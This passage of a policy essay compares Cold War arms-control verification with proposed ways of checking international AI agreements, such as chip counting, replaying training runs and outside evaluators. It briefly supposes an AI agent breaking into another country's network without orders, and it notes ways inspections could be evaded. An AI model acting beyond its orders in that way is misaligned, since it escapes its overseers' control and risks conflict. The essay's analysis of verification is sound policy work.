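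Soviet weakness explains why Moscow wanted to spend less, and most of the hardliners' evidence is about spending. But it does not explain why Gorbachev let Americans into a missile factory, which saved no money directly, or why Washington came to believe him. Weakness made him harder to believe, because a country that was weak but still aggressive might also have made cuts. The rivalry probably needed both causes to end as peacefully as it did.

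### Arrangements between enemies

Wheeler and colleagues think Gorbachev could accept intrusive inspection only because he had come to trust Reagan. Schelling had argued almost the opposite in 1960. He wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* that the superpowers' common interest in avoiding war "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that they might find it easier to act on that interest if both admitted their distrust.

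He pointed out that the two countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, because each expected the other to resume if it did. (The Soviets resumed in 1961.) He also wanted them to prepare for emergencies by agreeing who would contact whom and what evidence could calm the other side. For example, a few Soviet observers stationed around the United States could report home that nothing unusual was happening.

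The hotline of 1963 was a modest version of this. Its first major use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American planes heading towards the ship were only going to help. Without the message, they might have thought the planes were joining the war.

Schelling's and Wheeler's views are easier to reconcile when we consider what each arrangement reveals. A hotline reveals almost nothing, so enemies can install one while they still distrust each other. Inspectors in a missile factory may learn things that would help in a war, so a government needs some confidence before it lets them in.

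The confidence that inspections provide can be lost. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

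Satellites can still count silos and submarines but cannot detect how many warheads a missile carries. A cautious planner may assume that every missile is fully loaded, as the Air Force once assumed that its cameras had missed some missiles. The Arms Control Association reported in September 2026 that the United States, Russia and China were all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons.

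### What could be checked in AI

Advanced chips are probably the easiest part of AI to check. Few factories can make them, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and look for it later in a data centre. Large data centres are also hard to hide. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment.

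Small errors in the count could still matter. Suppose a country has two million H100s and inspectors can account for 98 percent of them. The other 40,000, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is several times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Leading models now use more, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

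Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training, with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors would repeat the training for some of those intervals on computers they trusted and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 1 percent of the intervals, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified interval. The chips themselves would also keep occasional records, to make it harder to hide a second training run.

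Methods already exist that governments could use to count chips, visit data centres and interview staff. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. But many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against a determined cheat. New security features would also take years to spread, because chips already in use would lack them.

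A finished model is harder to control than a missile. Inspectors who watched Pershing missiles burn knew that those missiles would never fly, but a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy. An agreement to limit training would therefore be easier to check than one that required states to destroy models they had already trained.

Inspection creates its own risks. Repeating part of a training run could reveal a company's data and methods, so inspectors might need a secure site where neither government could take anything out. New START's warhead covers are an encouraging precedent because they hid the warheads' design but let inspectors count them. Schelling worried that information about a rival's forces might also help an attacker find them. A complete list of data centres would carry the same risk, especially if governments were threatening sabotage under MAIM.

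Outside evaluators have begun to get some of the access that inspectors would need. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. The same month METR published a review of Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models. METR had seen examples that were missing from the public version, and they had led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

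These evaluators resemble the Americans who lived at Votkinsk, except that the company invited them and can ask them to leave. They would also do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust an American nonprofit's account of an American company.

### The proposals of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could be useful if one country's AI agent broke into the other's network without orders. The first country's government could explain what had happened before the other retaliated, but it would have to offer more than an explanation, as President Muffley has to in *Dr. Strangelove*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

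In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Arms Control Association quotes their warning that AI might soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve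 the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The prime minister's office announced in November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. None of these proposals yet gives one government the right to inspect another's data centres.

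Mazarr suggests an approach that relies less on inspection. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would make its society better able to survive cyberattacks and other harm from AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give either country total dominance. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

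Parts of his plan could conflict. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's progress, but also to hide and disperse parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other. He also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and Beijing could easily mistake that investment for racing.

### Would only the honest side comply?

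The most common objection to limits on AI is that they would bind only countries that kept their word. This objection has good historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. The INF treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

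Both examples are better arguments for inspection than against agreements. Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, but they have to catch important ones before the cheating side gains a decisive lead. If the honest side is six months ahead and discovers a secret project after two months, it can resume its own work and still be ahead. But if AI has already made the cheating side's research much faster, the discovery may come too late. Verification would therefore be most valuable before AI research is largely automated.

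The leading country could take a first step without waiting for an agreement. American companies are some months ahead of Chinese ones, so they might keep their lead even if they waited 60 to 90 days. But waiting would hardly reassure Beijing, since an America seeking dominance would also want AI it could control. Letting Chinese inspectors count the chips in one large data centre would be more informative, though the Americans could still be racing somewhere else. Opening every large data centre to inspectors would be much harder to fake, but Washington would probably consider it too dangerous unless China did the same.
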